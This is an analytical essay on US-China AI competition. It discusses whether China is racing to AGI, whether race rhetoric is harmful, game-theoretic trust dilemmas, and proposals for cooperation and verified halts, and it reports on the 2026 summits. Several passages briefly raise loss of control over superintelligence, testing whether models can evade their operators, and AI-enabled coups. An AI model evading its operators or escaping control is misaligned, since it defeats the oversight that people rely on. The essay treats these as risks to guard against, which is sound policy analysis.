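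In their model, the world is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Later work complicates that result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms risk causing the same disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. Secrecy may keep rivals from racing, but it also makes it hard to check whether they are showing restraint.

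### Is China racing to AGI?

American talk of a race can start one only if China is not already racing. Much of the public evidence suggests that China's government has other priorities.

The Chinese government's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread the technology through industry. Its target is to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that in November 2026 planning officials were still presenting the programme as a source of economic growth.

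In an article for The Wire China, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke looked for signs of an AGI race. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, but they relied partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so the two assessments are not independent.

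In its 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated by Trivium China (*What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*). Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but thinks the word "explore" shows that Beijing is not convinced that current methods are the only way to reach AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* also reads the phrase as cautious, with no suggestion that AGI is near.

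The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, may not mean AGI. In the discussion under *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one reader pointed out that Chinese AI plans had used the term since 2017, and preferred to translate it as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The poster noted that the term took up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. American wording can also mislead. In September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with China, but Trump uses that term for AI in general, and the Chinese announcement called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

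A government racing to AGI would probably concentrate its chips in a few places and give them to its best developers. China plans national computing hubs, but it wants to lease their capacity to many users, according to AI News' *China’s five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment*. Officials put the country's total capacity for AI at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, as Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) This large national total does not show how much any one developer can use. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which makes more sense for a government that wants its own chip industry than for one in a hurry to build AGI.

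As evidence on the other side, Brookings names two Chinese executives who talk about AGI, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. The Chinese government could later adopt their ambitions, as American officials adopted ideas from Silicon Valley. Spending might be better evidence than speeches. Brookings puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion in a single year, and Chinese spending on that scale would be hard to explain by factory software alone.

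The five-year plan is also more ambitious than its one phrase on AGI suggests. It promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a world leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Janes reports that the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese military's term for warfare that relies on AI, autonomous systems and networked information. By March 2026, Chinese developers had produced seven of the 28 most capable language models in one ranking, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), though its commentator found the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

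China is competing hard in AI, including military AI, and some of its companies want to build AGI. Its government's published plans prioritise the wide use of AI over building AGI quickly, but it could have a secret programme. Its priorities could also change quickly if Chinese leaders came to share Aschenbrenner's views about AGI.

### Has American talk changed Chinese policy?

American policy may already have influenced China's plans. The 15th Five-Year Plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. The plan devotes a full section to technological self-reliance, which Trivium China describes as a familiar priority. The controls may have strengthened that priority, but if so, China was responding to the loss of access to chips, and would probably have done so even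 if American officials had never mentioned a race.

The critics also predict that talk of a race will lead China to seek AGI. Rendall and colleagues say that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. They support this with an American magazine essay from August 2024, not with a decision by Chinese leaders.

Recent events offer a rough test of whether talk of a race makes one more likely. The commission called for its AGI project in November 2024, and the Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Yet the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 still gave priority to spreading AI through the economy. The more confident critics are that China has not started racing despite this talk, the less reason they have to think that talk alone will make it start.

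The critics could reply that China's response is slow or secret, or that Chinese officials pay more attention to what Washington does than to talk of a race. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has not behaved like a country in an all-out race, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. If Beijing discounts the talk for that reason, an actual American AGI project could alarm it far more than any speech has. The critics' argument would then apply most strongly to advocates who help bring about such a project.

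### Would advocates' silence change anything?

Defenders of race framing reply that the rivalry exists whatever safety advocates say. Presidents, senators and technology companies were describing AI as a race long before most advocates joined in, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now. In October 2026, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). It is hard to believe he would have answered differently if advocates had avoided talk of a race.

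The reply is strong as a claim about the total amount of race talk, but advocates may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Scientists helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole and nuclear winter, and people with safety concerns helped design the 2022 export controls. Officials can suspect a sales pitch when a chip company or an AI laboratory warns about China. They may take the same warning more seriously from people who fear AI, because those people seem to have less to gain.

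The reply is also in tension with the main reason for using race framing, which is that it persuades people in power. An advocate can hold both views by arguing that the framing may win a close vote in Congress without affecting Beijing. That is plausible for a minor testing bill, but less so for an essay like Aschenbrenner's, which was meant to change how governments think about superintelligence.

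### What critics would say instead

Some critics accept that advocates will discuss China but want them to change their wording. In August 2023, an AI safety researcher complained to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, about an item in its newsletter that listed smuggling among China's efforts to keep its access to chips. The researcher objected that this made the actions of many companies and individuals look like a single government plan. Companies also compete for chips with rivals in their own country, and Google probably cares more about Microsoft's supply than Alibaba's.

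The researcher advised writers to name whoever acted. A writer who means Chinese companies should say so, and one who thinks the government encouraged them should say that and give evidence. Someone worried that Beijing might take over private AI companies should explain that worry openly, because it depends on how quickly a government could seize their staff, models and chips, and people disagree widely about this. If Beijing could do it within weeks, "China" is a reasonable shorthand for all these actors.

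Another critic, a student of international relations, suggested that safety advocates raise alarm about particular dangers, such as the unrestricted release of hazardous models or the rapid spread of AI into weapons. Early in 2025, the release of DeepSeek's R1 caused great concern in Washington, largely because the company was Chinese. Far fewer people noticed that o3-mini was the first model to reach "medium risk" on OpenAI's scale for autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and acquiring resources. The critic thought that safety advocates should have treated o3-mini's rating as a greater concern than R1's release.

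Advocates can easily follow this advice when they argue for better security at AI laboratories, because they can talk about thieves and spies without saying that America must win. The advice helps less with export controls, which are meant to slow Chinese AI. Chinese officials can see that purpose no matter how advocates describe the controls.

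## The case for cooperation with China

Some critics of race framing also want advocates to argue for cooperation between the United States and China. The two countries would work together to make advanced AI less dangerous, or even agree to pause its development.

Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thought cheating would be too tempting. Any government that feared superintelligence would also realize that a lead of a few months could let one country dominate the other. Either country could resume work in secret and gain a decisive strategic advantage before the other responded, and each would expect the other to try. Nuclear treaties face a milder version of this problem, because a country that hides a few extra warheads still has to fear the other side's arsenal.

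In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept his premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments know this, but argue that these premises make racing self-defeating.

Katzke and Futerman also fear that an American project could provoke China to attack before the project succeeded. They see only two ways to avoid that risk if China understood the stakes. The United States might hide its project, but that would be hard with something so large. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but it would only think so in a close race, when the leader has no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to allow a six-month pause might also be long enough to provoke an attack.

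They also argue that people are most likely to lose control of AI under the same conditions that would give one country a decisive advantage. A country could dominate every rival only if its AI improved faster than others could copy it. That pace would leave little time for safety research, and safeguards that worked on one system might fail on a far more powerful successor.

Even a system that obeyed its owners could be dangerous to Americans. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have as great an advantage over the rest of the country as over China. That would make it much easier to stage a coup and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

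If AI improves gradually and rivals keep up, these dangers shrink, but so does the reason to race. Fear of American retaliation might also deter China from attacking, though Katzke and Futerman think China could risk a limited strike.

### When restraint pays

Aschenbrenner's objection resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it doubts the other will hold back.

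The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the outcomes are worth this much to the United States, and the same to China when the roles are reversed:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than two thirds.

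If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability. The United States would then race even if it were certain that China would hold back.

The dispute therefore depends first on whether one country can safely win the race alone. If it can, a treaty would need penalties harsh enough to outweigh the benefits of winning, and Aschenbrenner is right to doubt that such a treaty would last. If winning alone would probably lead to war or a loss of control, the main problem is how each country can check that the other is complying.

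Katzke and Futerman say those checks could be "far from perfect", because the worse a race would be for everyone, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will cooperate. In the example, lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 reduces the required probability from two thirds to a half.

But the required probability also depends on how bad it would be to hold back while the other side raced. If that outcome were worth −4 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 86% sure that China would hold back. The outcome would be very bad if racing gave the other side a decisive advantage, so the premise that Katzke and Futerman share with Aschenbrenner makes cooperation harder.

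One of their examples shows how demanding the standard could be. In it, American officials think there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, an outcome they consider just as bad. They would go ahead unless an agreement made them more than 90% sure that China was complying. If they added the risks of war and a coup, and put the total danger of going ahead at 30%, they would need to be only 70% sure.

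### Cooperation without trust

The least demanding proposal doesn't require either country to believe the other's promises. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls it "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He thinks that binding agreements are probably impossible for now, but that each country has its own reasons to make its AI safer and could learn from the other.

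American researchers could explain how they test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators. China could share its experience of making companies register and test their models, which Sheehan says it has done without dramatically slowing innovation. Some tests for an ability also reveal how to build it, so he would share only methods that help safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

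Talks would also give each government a better idea of what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders tend to assume that their rival is ignoring safety. American officials could not simply trust Chinese assurances, but Sheehan says a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. He would refuse if Beijing offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because he doubts that a half-hearted concession would achieve anything.

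In a trust dilemma, this kind of contact could make each side more confident that the other will hold back. It could also lower that confidence if the talks revealed that one side was doing very little. It would not reduce the temptation to cheat, since neither country would have agreed to any limit. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough.

### A joint laboratory

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious plan, in which the United States and China would create an AI company together. It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two countries would govern it equally and split the tax revenue from it. Both would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have to fear a sudden defeat.

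Goldstein and Salib, writing just after DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many Americans that China was catching up, argued that a closer race was a reason to cooperate. They compared the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. It might make sense to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent starts at the beginning, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

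The analogy is much less helpful when one country is clearly ahead. Alexander estimates that the United States leads by one to two years, so it might see itself as the runner near the finish. Goldstein and Salib also consider a race in which each step ahead is worth more than the last, and say that small gains are worth least when the rivals are level. But an early gain in such a race may decide who pulls away, which is a strong reason to compete hard from the start.

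The joint laboratory would also have to remain the best in the world, or each government would suspect the other of secretly keeping something better. Goldstein and Salib point to New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia reduced their nuclear stockpiles and checked each other's compliance. Those checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib see this as a reason to reduce tension over Taiwan. The breakdown also suggests that a dispute about something else could end inspections of AI.

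### A verified halt

Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty against building superintelligence. It would not restrict most other AI, because they do not think countries could enforce a treaty covering all AI.

Their reason comes from research on why arms control is rare. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see may also help a rival attack it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this problem is smallest when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones, and when it is not embedded throughout the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition.

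Katzke and Futerman think the US and China could agree to restrict superintelligence projects and verify that both complied. No economy would yet depend on superintelligence, and a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks. Countries could protect their secrets by running military AI away from the sites that inspectors visit.

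This is probably too optimistic. Companies already build enormous data centres for commercial AI, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. The chip-tracking bill before Congress would not solve this, because a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. Inspectors would have to look inside the data centres, where the secrets are kept. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or learned to do it with far less computing power.

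Inspectors would also have to work quickly. During an intelligence explosion, they might have only weeks to detect a violation.

An American lead would make a halt safer for the United States but less attractive to China. If both countries stopped while the United States was a year or two ahead, a Chinese project that cheated would have to catch up before it could overtake, while an American one would already be in front. China would therefore want stricter checks than the United States did, and even a treaty that both sides obeyed would keep China in second place. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that American talk of slowing down was a way to contain their country, especially when it came from someone like Amodei, who also wants to restrict China's supply of chips.

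A trust dilemma already assumes that both countries are selfish, so China's self-interest is a weak reason to doubt that it would cooperate. Americans often raise it, as Secretary of State Marco Rubio did in November 2026 when he said that the Chinese system would always act in its own best interest, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A more serious doubt is whether Chinese leaders agree that winning alone would be dangerous. If they believed they could control superintelligence and use it safely, they would want to cheat even if they were certain of American restraint. The same is true of American leaders, and inspections cannot show what either group believes.

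### The September summit

In 2026, the two governments began trying the least demanding kind of cooperation. Sheehan says they agreed to an official dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments promised another session of the dialogue in November and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but said analysts thought the small steps were worthwhile.

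Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments may also hesitate to use it, because a country that reports a serious incident tells its rival something about what its models can do.

Trump distanced himself from broader cooperation almost immediately. On 26 September, he told reporters he would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese AI efforts (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Three days later, he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

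That same day, 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors to check them, and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text allowed for these steps to become law later. The accord fits Sheehan's view that the most important safety decisions will be domestic, since it requires nothing of China. It also has no legal force, and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

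### What happened in November

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rubio said the same day that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that the government had nothing to announce.

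It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. Rubio's technical conversations may or may not have been part of the dialogue, and EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on AI safety but gives no details of the guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to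 coordinate on safety.

The agreement on military decisions addresses one way a war could start, in which a machine begins a fight that no person chose. It does not limit how powerful either country's AI may become, and Bessent did not explain how either side would check that the other was complying.

These small agreements survived considerable rivalry, so competition evidently does not rule out cooperation that slows neither side down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent praised the military agreement and, in the same interview, said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

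Trump's words suggest that it did hold back anything more ambitious, since he gave the American lead as his reason for keeping the two countries' efforts apart. But he had other objections, including harm to American companies, and might have refused anyway. Xi's calls for coordination are also hard to interpret. A country that is behind has much to gain if the leading country slows down, and asking for coordination is far easier than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.
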